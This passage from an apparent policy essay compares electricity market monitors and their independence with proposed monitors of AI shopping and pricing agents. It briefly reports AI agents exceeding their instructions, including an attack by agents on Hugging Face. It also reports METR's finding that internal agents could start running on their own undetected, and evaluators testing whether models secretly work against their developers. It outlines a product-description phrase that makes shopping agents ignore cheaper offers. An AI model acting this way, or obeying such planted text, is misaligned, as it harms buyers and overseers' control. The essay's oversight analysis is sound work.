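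| Effect on the market | Hilltop's customers paid $13,600 more for 400 grinders than they would have at $150 | Brookside's sales, and proof that $150 was the competitive price |
| Manipulative effect, if alleged | Nothing | A manipulation rule that covers retail prices |
| Other useful information | Hilltop's wholesale cost stayed at $110. In 100 reruns without Brookside's prices, its agent chose $156 on average | Brookside's costs, and a rerun of its agent |

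The monitor has a good account of what Hilltop's agent did and, from the reruns, why. An investigator with legal powers could fill most of the gaps about Brookside, but might not find an agreement, because there may never have been one. If there wasn't one, the monitor would be using FERC's form to describe legal conduct in detail.

An email in which the two owners agreed to stop undercutting each other would complete the referral, and the case would closely resemble the one against Topkins. Without such an email, the monitor should treat the matter as a flaw in the rules, like Northern's $79 bid. An electricity monitor can report such a flaw to the agency that approves the tariff. For online shops, the marketplace could rewrite its contract with Hilltop but has no authority over Brookside, so lawmakers, or a regulator they had empowered, would have to write a rule covering both.

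## What monitors may do besides referring cases

A new rule can take years to write, and buyers keep overpaying in the meantime. Electricity markets deal with the most obvious abuses much sooner, by replacing a bid that fails the tests for market power before it can set the price. Monitors help with this process, which operators call mitigation, but in most cases may not do it themselves. They have more freedom to publish their findings and recommend changes.

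### Why monitors don't correct bids themselves

Some monitors used to correct bids directly. While drafting Order 719, FERC proposed ending this practice for two reasons. First, a monitor that applies the tariff is doing the operator's work, which makes it subordinate to the company it is supposed to watch. Second, a monitor that corrects bids and then reports on the market's health is partly judging its own work. If it had let too many of Northern's bids through, it would have a reason to call the resulting prices competitive.

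The order lists nine commenters in favor of the proposal and 14 against. The opponents thought the operator had the worse conflict of interest, because the sellers are its customers and a large seller can threaten to leave. Indianapolis Power & Light feared that an operator might use mitigation to punish companies that disagreed with its plans. New York's operator estimated that it would need five to eight more employees to duplicate the monitor's work.

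They also disagreed about discretion. New England's operator argued that sellers keep searching for strategies that fixed tests miss, and that a skilled monitor who can look into anything unusual discourages them from experimenting. Some supporters of the proposal wanted clear numerical tests and automation, so that nobody would have discretion to abuse.

FERC settled on a compromise that Potomac Economics had suggested. Prospective mitigation changes a bid's price or physical terms, such as a plant's start-up time, before the auction uses the bid. Retrospective mitigation adjusts bills afterward. Monitors may do retrospective but not prospective mitigation, because only prospective mitigation changes market outcomes. FERC made an exception for hybrids, where the internal monitor may do both kinds if the external monitor checks the quality of its work. The exception applies only in New England,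 which has the only hybrid.

Any monitor may still supply the inputs, including reference levels. On the hot day in the earlier example, the software replaced Northern's $250 bid because the gas plant's reference level was $30. With a reference level of $200, the same bid would have passed. A monitor that calculates reference levels therefore still decides much of the outcome, and it partly judges its own work when it reports on the market. FERC reduced this conflict without removing it. FERC also told operators to write mitigation rules that leave as little discretion as possible, whoever applies them.

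The operator can also disagree with its monitor about whether a seller broke the rules. In December 2018, PJM's monitor asked FERC to direct PJM to find that a seller had violated its fuel cost policy. FERC refused a year later in its *Order Denying Complaint* (2019).

### How much mitigation lowers prices

The operator's software makes the corrections within the auction, and nobody has to approve each one. A seller whose bid fails can still sell its power at the market price.

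Corrections are rare, but their number is a poor measure of how mitigation affects prices, because sellers know the thresholds and can stay just below them. On the hot day, the region needs at least 100 MW from Northern's gas plant. Northern could bid up to the federal cap of $1,000 without mitigation, but with it the highest bid that avoids correction is $180, which raises the price by exactly $100.

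| Situation | Northern's gas bid | Price | Buyers pay for the hour | Bids corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,200,000 | 0 |
| Mitigation | $180 | $180 | $216,000 | 0 |
| Northern bids its cost | $30 | $80 | $96,000 | 0 |

In this example, mitigation saves buyers $984,000 without correcting any bids, so anyone who judged it by the software's log would conclude that it did nothing. Buyers still pay $120,000 more than they would if Northern bid its cost.

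Measuring the effect of mitigation in a real market would require comparing prices with and without it, and operators are unlikely to turn it off for an experiment. Comparisons between years or regions also reflect differences in fuel prices, weather and competition. New England's average markups, for example, are low, but mitigation is in place there, so it is unclear how much of that is due to the rules and how much to competition between sellers. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that mitigation helps when one seller is indispensable.

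### Correcting agents that act in seconds

An electricity auction has a built-in pause because bids arrive before the software sets the price, even in markets that run every few minutes. But in online shopping, Hilltop's agent can post a new price and Maya's agent can pay it seconds later.

FERC's division of labor would mostly still work at this speed, because mitigation is already automatic. The monitor supplies numbers in advance and reviews the results later, and only the software acts in between. The main effect of faster trading is that nobody could consult the monitor about an unusual case before it affects someone, so more of the rules would have to be written in advance.

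Replacing a suspicious price is harder. Electricity software can substitute $30 for Northern's bid and leave the plant running, but nobody has a reliable reference level for coffee grinders. The crude alternative is to stop the agent. A marketplace could also freeze Hilltop's price, or let its agent lower prices but not raise them until a person has checked. The developer of Maya's agent could hold a purchase until she confirms it.

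Financial markets have the most experience with automatic halts. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterward, but many individual shares kept falling. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from the shares' prices moments before. Regulators then introduced pauses that stop trading in a share on every exchange at once.

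Online shops would have the same problem, but the same solution wouldn't be available. Hilltop's marketplace could pause its sellers' agents, but Brookside would carry on because it sells through its own website.

### Who should be able to stop an agent

The marketplace, developer or payment company is in the best position to stop an agent quickly, under rules that everyone knows in advance. But these companies have the conflict of interest that worried the opponents of FERC's proposal. If Meta blocked one of Muse's purchases, it would lose its cut of the transaction. A marketplace that sells its own products might be too eager to halt a competitor's agent. The monitor would therefore need a record of every halt and of every case where the rules called for a halt but none occurred.

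The monitor has less to gain from sales and may be able to see a problem that spans several companies. But if it could stop agents itself, it would again be judging its own work, and it would need a live connection to every platform. It seems more reasonable to give the monitor a narrow emergency power to order a pause of up to a day when harm is spreading across platforms. A regulator would have to approve anything longer. Someone else would have to review how the monitor used this power, much as an external monitor has to check an internal monitor's corrections in a hybrid.

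Asking a person to decide is the slowest option. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while employees tried to work out what was wrong. Asking a person works better when a delay does little harm. Maya can confirm a grinder purchase in the evening, but a chain of price increases among a thousand shops could run its course before then. Tomašev and colleagues proposed a system in which automatic circuit breakers act first and human overseers can then step in. That order seems right for fast-moving cases.

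How readily to stop an agent depends on what a mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that a flag is correct, stopping the agent is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrongful stop

Only about 4.5 percent of flags from the screen in the earlier example were correct, so acting on one is worthwhile only if the harm prevented when the flag is correct is more than 21 times the cost of a wrongful stop. If confirming a purchase takes $1 worth of Maya's time and prevents a $34 overpayment when the flag is correct, asking her is worthwhile. But if closing Hilltop's shop for a day costs it $1,000 in profit, a single flag justifies closing it only if that would prevent more than $21,000 of harm. Hilltop's customers overpaid by only $13,600 in total in the specimen referral.

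With a second, independent screen, about 69 percent of the remaining flags were correct, and the required harm falls to about $440. Freezing Hilltop's price would also cost much less than closing the shop. A platform should therefore start with less costly measures and save full halts for strong evidence or severe harm. It also has to consider when to stop an agent, because one that has bought a nonrefundable flight but not yet booked the hotel may do more damage by stopping there than by finishing.

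Correction after the fact carries over more easily. If an enforcer later found that Hilltop had broken a rule, the monitor could calculate the refund amounts and a card network could return $34 to Maya. Refunds would work badly for cryptocurrency payments and for sellers that had disappeared, and they wouldn't help customers who saw the high price and didn't buy.

### Reports and recommendations

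In their annual reports, which many call State of the Market reports, monitors usually describe prices, test for market power, judge how competitive the market is and list recommendations. Because the reports come out on a schedule, a monitor can publish bad news without accusing anyone or waiting for a scandal. Readers can also compare years, for instance to see whether sellers are jointly pivotal more often than before. The rules let monitors issue extra reports whenever they consider it necessary.

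A monitor sends its recommendations to the operator, FERC's staff, state regulators and market participants, but FERC's rule forbids the monitor from putting its own market design into effect. The operator files rule changes, and if its monitor disagrees with one, FERC expects the operator to say so. Old Dominion, an electric cooperative, wanted operators to file the monitor's alternative as well, but FERC didn't require it.

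PJM's monitor can file complaints itself, so it can act when the operator is unwilling to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019) treats FERC's decision to uphold that right as a real expansion of the monitor's role, which had been closer to an adviser's.

Some advice gets results quickly. In October 2024, PJM (2024) publicly disputed its monitor's analysis of a capacity auction, arguing in part that requiring all power sources to offer their capacity wouldn't overcome the shortage. By early December, PJM was planning to ask FERC to extend the requirement to every source with the right to deliver capacity, according to RTO Insider's *EL25-18*. But the monitor's recommendations on cost-based offers, fuel cost policies and price documentation have gone unadopted for a decade or more.

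The share of a monitor's recommendations that the operator adopts would be a natural but crude measure of the monitor's influence. It would count a recommendation about a missing document the same as one about a rule worth billions of dollars. A monitor could also raise its score by recommending only what the operator already planned to do.

### The dispute over data centers

The most expensive recent test of a monitor's advice concerns PJM's capacity auctions. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand. New data centers raise the forecast, which raises the price for other customers too.

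Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculated that existing and expected data centers had raised the cost of the auction for 2027/2028 by $6.5 billion, or 65.5 percent. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. In the next auction, in the summer of 2026, the price hit its cap and PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to Power Magazine. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

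The monitor had already tried to force a change in November 2025, when it filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM may connect large new data centers only when it can serve them reliably (Monitoring Analytics, 2025). FERC unanimously rejected the complaint in March 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to solve it, and the monitor hadn't shown that PJM's rules were unjust without the authority to reject large loads. FERC added that the complaint raised "very important issues".

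Consumer advocates from five states had supported the monitor, while power companies and data center companies had opposed it. Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, had also opposed it because they found its request too vague, though they shared its worries about reliability and cost. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed about the problem too but rejected the monitor's remedy. He preferred to speed up new power plants and encourage data centers to cut their use when supply was tight.

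PJM's board had chosen a different approach in January. Under its plan, new data centers could bring their own generation or accept cuts in their supply before an emergency became severe (PJM, 2026). PJM would also buy extra capacity in a separate "backstop" purchase. The monitor wanted the backstop to be a full auction, selling only 15-year commitments, for data centers that didn't bring their own power (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Other customers would then not pay for power plants that served data centers, or for data centers that never opened.

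The board later moved toward the monitor's position. PJM (2026) said in an August letter to a state senator that the board had told its staff to leave further large new customers out of the demand used in auctions from 2029/2030 onward. PJM's president, Mills (2026), wrote in September that PJM had proposed this to FERC.

FERC then approved only part of the backstop plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut off new data centers first in a shortage (Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*).

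In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction, due on December 9, until data centers were out of the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). PJM's board refused. Advocates from five states then asked FERC to order a separate auction for data centers. PJM replied that this was a "sweeping change" unsuited to an emergency proceeding (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). PJM's chair, Paula Conboy, said that the price cap protected customers and that removing data centers' demand could weaken reliability. As of December 2, the auction was still going ahead.

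The monitor's analysis gave consumer advocates a dollar figure and a specific remedy to argue for, and PJM's board eventually accepted part of that remedy. Governors and the White House were also pressing for protection from data center costs, so the monitor doesn't deserve all the credit. Its advice also couldn't stop an auction, and the advocates warned that FERC might be unable to undo the results afterward. Customers may therefore not get their money back even if the monitor is later proved right.

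The case also shows why a monitor's advice should not be binding. The monitor is well suited to the technical job of calculating what data centers cost other customers, but whether data centers should pay separately or wait for a connection is a political choice about who bears the cost of growth. Even people who accepted the monitor's numbers disagreed with its recommendation.

### A quarterly report on AI agents

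Monitors of AI agents could adopt publication more easily than mitigation, because publication requires data and a budget but no power over anyone's transactions. A quarterly report on shopping and pricing agents could start with the following measures.

| Measure | Main source of data |
|---|---|
| Number and value of agents' purchases, and the share the monitor can see | Developers and card networks |
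| How often agents passed over a cheaper equivalent offer, at shops that pay commission and shops that don't | Queries run at developers |
| How often purchases broke the user's instructions | Developers' logs and payment disputes |
| How often competing sellers' prices rose together, and which moved first | Marketplaces and public websites |
| Number of halts, and the share that proved mistaken | Platforms |
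| Past recommendations and what companies did about them | The monitor |

How to interpret the monitor's other figures depends on the share of purchases it can see. If measured steering fell from 9 percent of purchases to 5 percent while many users moved to agents on their own computers, the actual rate might not have fallen. The monitor would also have to keep its definitions steady or recalculate earlier years, since a new method alone can change the results, as it did for New England's markups.

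Developers update their agents often, so a quarterly average may combine two very different models. A November report on the summer may describe a model that nobody uses anymore. The monitor should break down its figures by version and publish short notices between reports when it finds something urgent. It should also name the large developers, since users can't choose a better agent from an anonymous list. Small sellers like Hilltop could remain anonymous unless an enforcer took action against them.

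The recommendations need more adaptation, because no single operator would receive them. The monitor might ask a developer to stop favoring shops that pay commission, a marketplace to change how it ranks products, or lawmakers to restrict instructions telling agents to follow a rival's prices. A law could require companies to answer within 90 days and explain any refusal, and it could let the monitor publish the answers.

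### Flaws that others could exploit

The monitor might discover that a certain phrase in a product description makes several shopping agents ignore cheaper offers. A public report would warn Maya, but it would also show dishonest shops how to do it.

An electricity monitor may tell only the operator and FERC about such a flaw, and it must explain why wider circulation would be dangerous. In Order 719, FERC added that the monitor should release the information once the danger has passed. The American Public Power Association had suggested releasing it when, for example, the operator changed its tariff or upgraded its software.

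The first part of the rule carries over well, because the monitor could tell the affected developers and the regulator about the phrase before telling anyone else. The second part needs changing. An operator can close a loophole for a whole electricity market with one correction, but several developers would each have to fix their own agents, and some people would keep running old models on their own computers. The danger might never completely pass, and a developer might be happy to keep an embarrassing flaw secret forever.

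Software security researchers face the same problem and often set a deadline. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An agent monitor could do the same, with extensions for severe flaws that are hard to fix. In the meantime, it could advise users, without revealing the phrase, to personally approve purchases from unfamiliar shops.

A seller that knows the threshold for one of the monitor's screens can price just below it, as Northern did with its $180 bid. Even so, if crossing a threshold automatically halts an agent or changes its price, the threshold should be public so that companies can comply with it and challenge mistakes. A screen that only alerts an analyst can stay secret, because a false alarm doesn't affect the seller until someone has looked at the evidence.

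## How market monitors lose and keep their independence

The market operator pays the monitor that judges it, although the money ultimately comes from customers. PJM, for example, funds its monitor through a separate charge.

An operator's managers can get milder criticism from the market monitor without threatening anyone. They can move two analysts to another department, ask for one more review of a draft, or decline to pay for a study they didn't want. Any of these may also be ordinary good management, so interference is hard to prove.

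### Bowring's complaint against PJM

In 2007, Joseph Bowring, who now heads an outside firm, ran PJM's internal monitoring unit as a PJM employee. On April 5 of that year, he told a FERC conference that PJM's managers were interfering with his work. Giberson, in *Pjm Market Monitor Reports Interference from Management*, quotes his complaint that management saw the monitor as "first an employee of PJM" who had to follow the chain of command. That week, PJM had announced that it was leaning toward replacing the internal unit with an outside monitor.

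Within three weeks, consumer advocates, electric cooperatives and state regulators had filed two complaints with FERC. The complaints relied entirely on Bowring's short statement, so FERC requested documents from both sides and reviewed more than 2,700 pages. The table compares the accounts of the main incidents given in FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007).

| Incident | Bowring's account | PJM's reply and other evidence |
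|---|---|---|
| 2005 annual report | The chief operating officer ordered him to remove a new section, which found that one market lacked a competitive structure | Her email suggested that he check the new analysis with two senior employees. He kept the analysis but put off the conclusion |
| Committee presentation | Managers stopped him from presenting his analysis | He conceded that there were problems exchanging slides on time, and he explained his views at the meeting without them |
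| Staff | PJM targeted two of his employees for transfer | They accepted jobs that suited their expertise and still gave the unit 30 percent of their time. One, whom a vice president had allegedly threatened, told PJM's personnel department that he didn't feel intimidated |
| Database | PJM proposed putting a vice president in charge of the unit's database, including data the unit had added | PJM hadn't adopted the proposal and said it wouldn't affect the unit's access |
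| Request from New Jersey | PJM refused to let him analyze an auction for the state's regulator | The tariff didn't give him a right to do new analyses for states |

Relations were clearly bad. Before the committee meeting, a vice president went to the monitoring unit, found that Bowring was out, and demanded the slides from his staff. The vice president later apologized.

FERC found no tariff violation in any of these incidents, and Bowring hadn't formally alleged one. In January 2007 he had called one of PJM's actions a violation in an email to FERC's staff, but he declined to make a referral. In June he told FERC that PJM's conduct could escalate into a violation if nobody stopped it.

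PJM's tariff at the time made the monitor responsible to PJM's president as well as its board, so managers could supervise Bowring closely without violating the tariff. The finding that cleared PJM therefore did not establish that he was independent of management. PJM's internal procedures required him to give management advance copies of reports meant for FERC, the states or the public, and FERC considered these procedures a reasonable form of coordination.

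The dispute over the annual report was the most serious. FERC thought it had done little harm, because Bowring's analysis stayed in the report and he agreed that the published conclusions were accurate. But he also said they weren't the unit's full conclusions. The report left out the monitor's verdict, which matters because few readers work through the calculations and many rely on the verdict.

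FERC did find an "unusual degree of supervision" and said the tension could compromise the monitor's work. Its preliminary finding was that the monitor should answer only to PJM's board or an independent board committee, and it told the parties to negotiate the rest.

### Objections to the investigation

The state regulators and consumer advocates wanted a hearing with witnesses. They complained that FERC hadn't established whether the chief operating officer gave the alleged order, or why. They also objected that FERC had relied on a PJM personnel employee for evidence that the transferred analyst felt no pressure.

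FERC turned them down in March 2008. By then the parties had agreed on new rules for the monitor, and FERC saw no purpose in a trial over the old ones. The decision was practical, but it left other operators without a clear ruling on the limits of their managers' power over a monitor.

PJM's board had commissioned its own inquiry, which produced a 251-page report in November 2007. The investigators looked into PJM's handling of the 2004 tip about a plant's high prices and found no evidence that anyone at PJM had tried to suppress information about the plant. Giberson thought the details supported this conclusion but also showed managers resisting Bowring's efforts. Jay Hancock, a columnist at the Baltimore Sun, complained that the inquiry had produced hundreds of pages but no changes.

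### The settlement

In August 2007 PJM had offered to turn the unit into an outside firm and keep Bowring as monitor for two years, but the complainants opposed the offer. The December settlement gave Bowring's new company, Monitoring Analytics, a six-year contract and a first budget of about $9.28 million.

The company also got direct access to PJM's data. According to Giberson's *PJM Settles Market Monitoring Dispute, Bowring to Lead External Market Monitoring Unit*, PJM could dismiss the company only with FERC's approval, and FERC would settle any dispute over the company's budget. For the first six years, anyone who wanted to change the arrangement without the other parties' consent generally had to meet an unusually strict legal test.

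PJM's managers kept control over operations. The monitor could tell them they were applying a rule wrongly and take the disagreement to FERC, but couldn't order them to act differently.

The states seem to have cared more about these protections than about whether the monitor was internal or external. In April several state officials opposed a purely external monitor and asked for an internal one that reported directly to the board. They later supported an outside firm that was much harder to dismiss than Bowring had been as an employee.

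### What each safeguard protects against

In October 2008, Order 719 gave monitors in all FERC-regulated markets some of the same protections, though PJM's settlement went further in several ways.

| Pressure on the monitor | FERC's general rule | PJM's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Managers supervise the person who judges them | The monitor reports to the board without its management members, or to an independent committee of the board | The monitor is independent of everyone except FERC and, for certain matters, the board |
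| Managers soften or delay a report | The operator may not alter reports or dictate conclusions | Nobody has a right to preview, alter or delay the monitor's work |
| Managers squeeze the budget | The operator must provide adequate resources | The monitor prepares the budget, the board reviews it and FERC settles disputes |
| The operator dismisses the monitor | No specific protection | The contract can't end until FERC finds that the board has justified ending it and there is a successor |

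The operator's chief executive often sits on its board, so without a rule removing managers from the reporting line, the monitor might have to explain a costly mistake to a group that includes the person who made it.

The ban on altering reports still lets managers comment on drafts. In 2006 FERC allowed the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) to review its monitor's drafts as long as it didn't force any changes. Comments can catch errors before a report is published, but answering the same managers' objections every quarter can wear a monitor down. PJM's rule handles this better because the monitor can show managers a draft but they can't demand one.

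An operator that controls a monitor's budget can suppress findings as effectively as one that controls the text of its reports, because a monitor with too few analysts will publish fewer findings. It therefore helps to have someone other than the operator decide budget disputes. PJM's board also consults an advisory committee of state regulators when it reviews the monitor's budget.

Other rules deal with pressure from the bidders. Under FERC's ethics standards, monitors and their employees can't have a material financial interest in a company that trades in the market, with possible exceptions for investments such as mutual funds. An analyst who owned shares in Northern, for example, would lose money by exposing its fake outage. Monitors and their employees also can't trade in the market, accept more than trivial gifts from market participants, or take outside pay for expert testimony about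 the market. California applies similar restrictions to its committee of outside experts, according to CAISO's *Decision on market surveillance committee appointments* (2026).

The rule on later jobs is milder. Employees seeking work with a market participant must tell a supervisor and step aside from matters that affect that company, but they can take the job. People move around the industry. RTO Insider's *Former ERCOT Market Monitor Joins SPP's MMU* reports that SPP's head monitor left for an executive position at the Texas operator, ERCOT. SPP replaced him with Carrie Bivens, who had monitored the Texas market and then worked for the power producer NextEra Energy Resources (SPP, 2024).

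The rule allows such moves, and they bring in people who understand how companies trade. A ban would make it harder to hire good analysts. But stepping aside from one company's cases does little to remove the conflict of interest for an analyst who hopes to work for a power company in five years and doesn't want to upset any of them.

### The complaints at SPP

A monitor's formal reporting line may not be followed in practice. SPP's internal monitor is supposed to answer to the board's Oversight Committee. In 2016, almost eight years after FERC issued Order 719, its auditors found that SPP executives had been sitting in on the committee's meetings with the monitor, Utility Dive reported. Executives had also taken part in evaluating the monitor's director, approving its budget and adjusting its employees' pay.

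The auditors recommended that the committee take over these decisions and that employees' bonuses depend only on their monitoring work. SPP accepted all the recommendations and had already carried out many of them. It emphasized that the auditors had found no instance of improper influence and said the audit validated its use of an internal monitor.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because employees usually know what the executives who set their pay would like to hear. Executives can therefore influence them without giving an instruction that auditors could find. The monitor and plant owners also disagreed at the time about what to pay gas plants that SPP ordered to run. SPP's chief executive, Nick Brown, said the operator hadn't been able to get them to agree. The monitor insisted that owners couldn't simply name their own costs.

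RTO Insider's *Lessons Unlearned*, a series on monitors' independence, reports a more serious accusation by two former SPP monitors, who say that SPP fired them for voicing concerns about its interference. The series also reports that FERC effectively ended its 13-month inquiry without interviewing Joshua W. Martin III of the Oversight Committee, whom the series calls a key witness. The accusation is one side's account, which the auditors did not confirm and do not seem to have fully tested.

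Until about 18 months before the series appeared, the monitor generally filed testimony with FERC only as part of SPP's filings. A monitor can disagree with its operator in such a filing, but doing so would be awkward. The later change in this practice is some indirect evidence that the monitor was becoming more independent.

RTO Insider partly blames Order 719, in which FERC balanced monitors' independence against operators' freedom to run their own organizations. The criticism has some merit, because the general rule lets an operator fire its monitor without FERC's approval. But SPP's executives had become involved in matters that the existing rule was meant to keep from them, so a stricter rule would also have needed someone to check that SPP followed it.

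SPP changed how it hired its next head monitor. In April 2017, the five independent directors on the Oversight Committee chose Keith Collins from California's grid operator after a national search, according to SPP's *Keith Collins to oversee Southwest Power Pool Market Monitoring Unit* (2017).

### The dispute over the Midwest's power lines

MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, has an outside monitor, Potomac Economics, and objected mainly to what the monitor chose to study. In December 2024, MISO's board approved a group of transmission projects estimated to cost $21.8 billion. Potomac's president, David Patton, had spent a year criticizing the plan, arguing that MISO overstated both the need for the lines and their benefits. RTO Insider's *Board Orders MISO to Get Answers on IMM’s Role in Tx Planning* reports that the board told MISO to seek guidance on the monitor's role.

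In May 2025 MISO asked FERC to declare that "unsolicited" work on its long-range transmission plans was outside the monitor's job and that MISO didn't have to pay for it. The monitor, Potomac Economics, had spent more than 600 hours on this work in 2023 and 2024, costing about $300,000, according to Utility Dive. That was tiny compared with the cost of the planned transmission lines, so the dispute was mostly about the monitor's authority.

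MISO said planning the grid was its own responsibility and the monitor was more like an auditor of the markets. MISO offered to hire a third party to monitor its long-range planning. The utilities that own transmission lines agreed with MISO, and a group that promotes transmission worried that the monitor's authority would keep expanding.

Potomac replied that the tariff required it to evaluate any MISO action that affected the markets, and that new power lines obviously affected them. A new line can relieve congestion that a new power plant or battery would otherwise have been paid to relieve. The monitors of PJM and New England supported Potomac, as did consumer advocates from several states, and 10 of the region's 15 state utility commissions asked FERC to reject the petition. The Illinois attorney general's office argued that a monitor that worked only on request would defeat the purpose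 of having one. That seems right, because an operator is unlikely to request studies of its own worst decisions.

FERC ruled against MISO in July 2025, finding that the tariff "unambiguously" allowed the monitor to review transmission planning, Utility Dive reported. In a concurring statement, Chairman Mark Christie praised Patton and said the job required a willingness to risk one's position. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote in a separate statement that the monitor should focus on how plans affect the market. Rosner didn't want the ruling to create a new transmission monitor, and he regretted that MISO and Potomac hadn't settled what was essentially a contract dispute.

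The ruling protected the monitor's budget as well as its freedom to speak. If MISO had won, Potomac could perhaps have kept criticizing the plan at its own expense, but few firms would do that for long.

### PJM and Texas after 2008

PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, still faced pressure after the settlement but kept its post. Christie, who was a state regulator in PJM's region for 17 years, recalled that special interests had wanted the monitor "muzzled or fired" and that state regulators and consumer advocates had defended it. He didn't name the special interests or give dates.

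In Texas, by contrast, state law has the utility commission choose and supervise the monitor, while ERCOT pays for it. This protects the monitor from ERCOT better than from the commission. In March 2021, after a winter storm had caused days of blackouts, the monitor, Potomac Economics, told the commission that ERCOT had kept prices at the $9,000 cap for more than a day too long, at a cost of about $16 billion. The commission, which had itself ordered the use of the cap during the blackouts, declined to correct the prices. Potomac still holds the monitoring contract despite its criticism.

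### Internal and external monitors compared

An internal monitor depends on its employer for promotions, pay and colleagues. The problems at PJM in 2007 and SPP in 2016 both came from these ties. An outside firm avoids most of them, but the operator can decline to renew its contract or refuse to pay for particular work, as MISO tried to do.

Bowring monitored PJM first as an employee and later as the head of an outside firm, so his career comes closest to a direct comparison of the two arrangements. While he was an employee, he put off a conclusion about one market after a manager objected. In November 2025, when he was running the outside firm, he filed a complaint against PJM over data centers, and he still began a new contract two months later. But the settlement also gave him a long contract and protection from dismissal, so the move outside can't fully explain the difference.

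The number of clients a monitor has may also matter. Monitoring Analytics was founded to monitor PJM, so losing that contract would presumably be a disaster for it, whereas Potomac would still have three other markets if it lost one. FERC (2020) allowed Potomac to bring a complaint against PJM, which wasn't one of its clients. But a firm with several operators as clients may try to avoid a reputation for causing trouble, although Potomac's fight with MISO suggests that this risk can be exaggerated.

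Internal units can have better protection than SPP's once had. California's operator has a separate committee, elected by the board, to oversee its monitoring department, according to CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring (DMM) Oversight Committee*. An internal monitor may also hear about problems earlier because its analysts work alongside the people who run the market.

On this evidence, an outside firm with a long contract and a regulator's protection from dismissal has the strongest position. But the evidence comes from a few disputes that became public, so we can learn little from it about monitors who gave way quietly. An outside firm could easily be weaker than a well-protected internal unit if its contract came up for renewal every year and nobody reviewed the operator's decision whether to renew it.

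### When a monitor goes too far or stays too long

Operators and companies also complain that monitors have too much freedom. PJM's managers made a similar complaint in 2007, and FERC described the dispute as one between independence and accountability. A monitor's mistakes can be expensive if regulators trust it.

FERC has sometimes limited a monitor's role. In early 2008, PJM's monitor proposed to calculate the cost of building new power plants and file the figures with FERC each year. These figures help determine prices in capacity auctions. Electricity Forum's *FERC approves plan to limit MMU's authority* reports that FERC ruled that only PJM could make such filings. The monitor kept the job of checking the limits on individual sellers' bids.

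The Midwest dispute over power lines continued after FERC's ruling. When several states asked FERC to overturn the plan, Potomac Economics (2025) filed comments estimating that the plan would cost each family in the region more than $2,500. A new group that says it represents ratepayers then questioned the monitor's contacts with those states, according to RTO Insider's *Group Raises Questions over MISO IMM Involvement in $22B Tx Plan Complaint*.

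The group's concern is reasonable even if the monitor's analysis was correct. States need to talk to the monitor, but a monitor that helped them plan a case would look like their consultant, and the other side would have less reason to trust its next report. The monitor could reduce this problem by publishing its analysis and giving every party the same answers.

Long tenure is harder to deal with. Bowring has monitored PJM for more than two decades, which gives him knowledge no newcomer could match, but nobody else has had a chance to find what his methods miss. The rule that makes it hard for PJM to remove a monitor for being too critical would make it equally hard to replace one that had become complacent.

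Operators' boards have started to collect opinions on how well their monitors perform. PJM's board uses an outside mediator to receive anonymous comments from companies and other interested parties, according to PJM's *Independent Market Monitor*. Anonymity lets a small company criticize a monitor that may later investigate it, but it also lets a company with a grudge hide its motive. MISO's board opened a review of its monitor's practices around the time the ratepayer group raised its questions. The review could improve the monitor's work, but it could also look like a warning because it came so soon after the operator lost its case against the monitor.

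## Who pays and admits the monitors of AI companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Each company chooses its evaluators, sets the limits of their access and can decline to invite them back, so it has more control over them than an electricity market operator has over its monitor.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

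In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. Both announcements followed a series of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

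Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving internal access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government, and the banks can't ask them to leave.

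OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | Team or length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models |
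| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers on site | What happens inside a model during training |

None of these evaluators would examine Maya's purchase. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to monitoring agents in use, because it covers agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start running on their own without anyone knowing, but only on a small scale, and that the companies could still shut them down.

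A shopping agent that favored shops paying commission could pass all of these assessments. The agreements are therefore better evidence of how an outside body gains access to an AI company than of how to monitor a market.

### How the terms compare with a market monitor's

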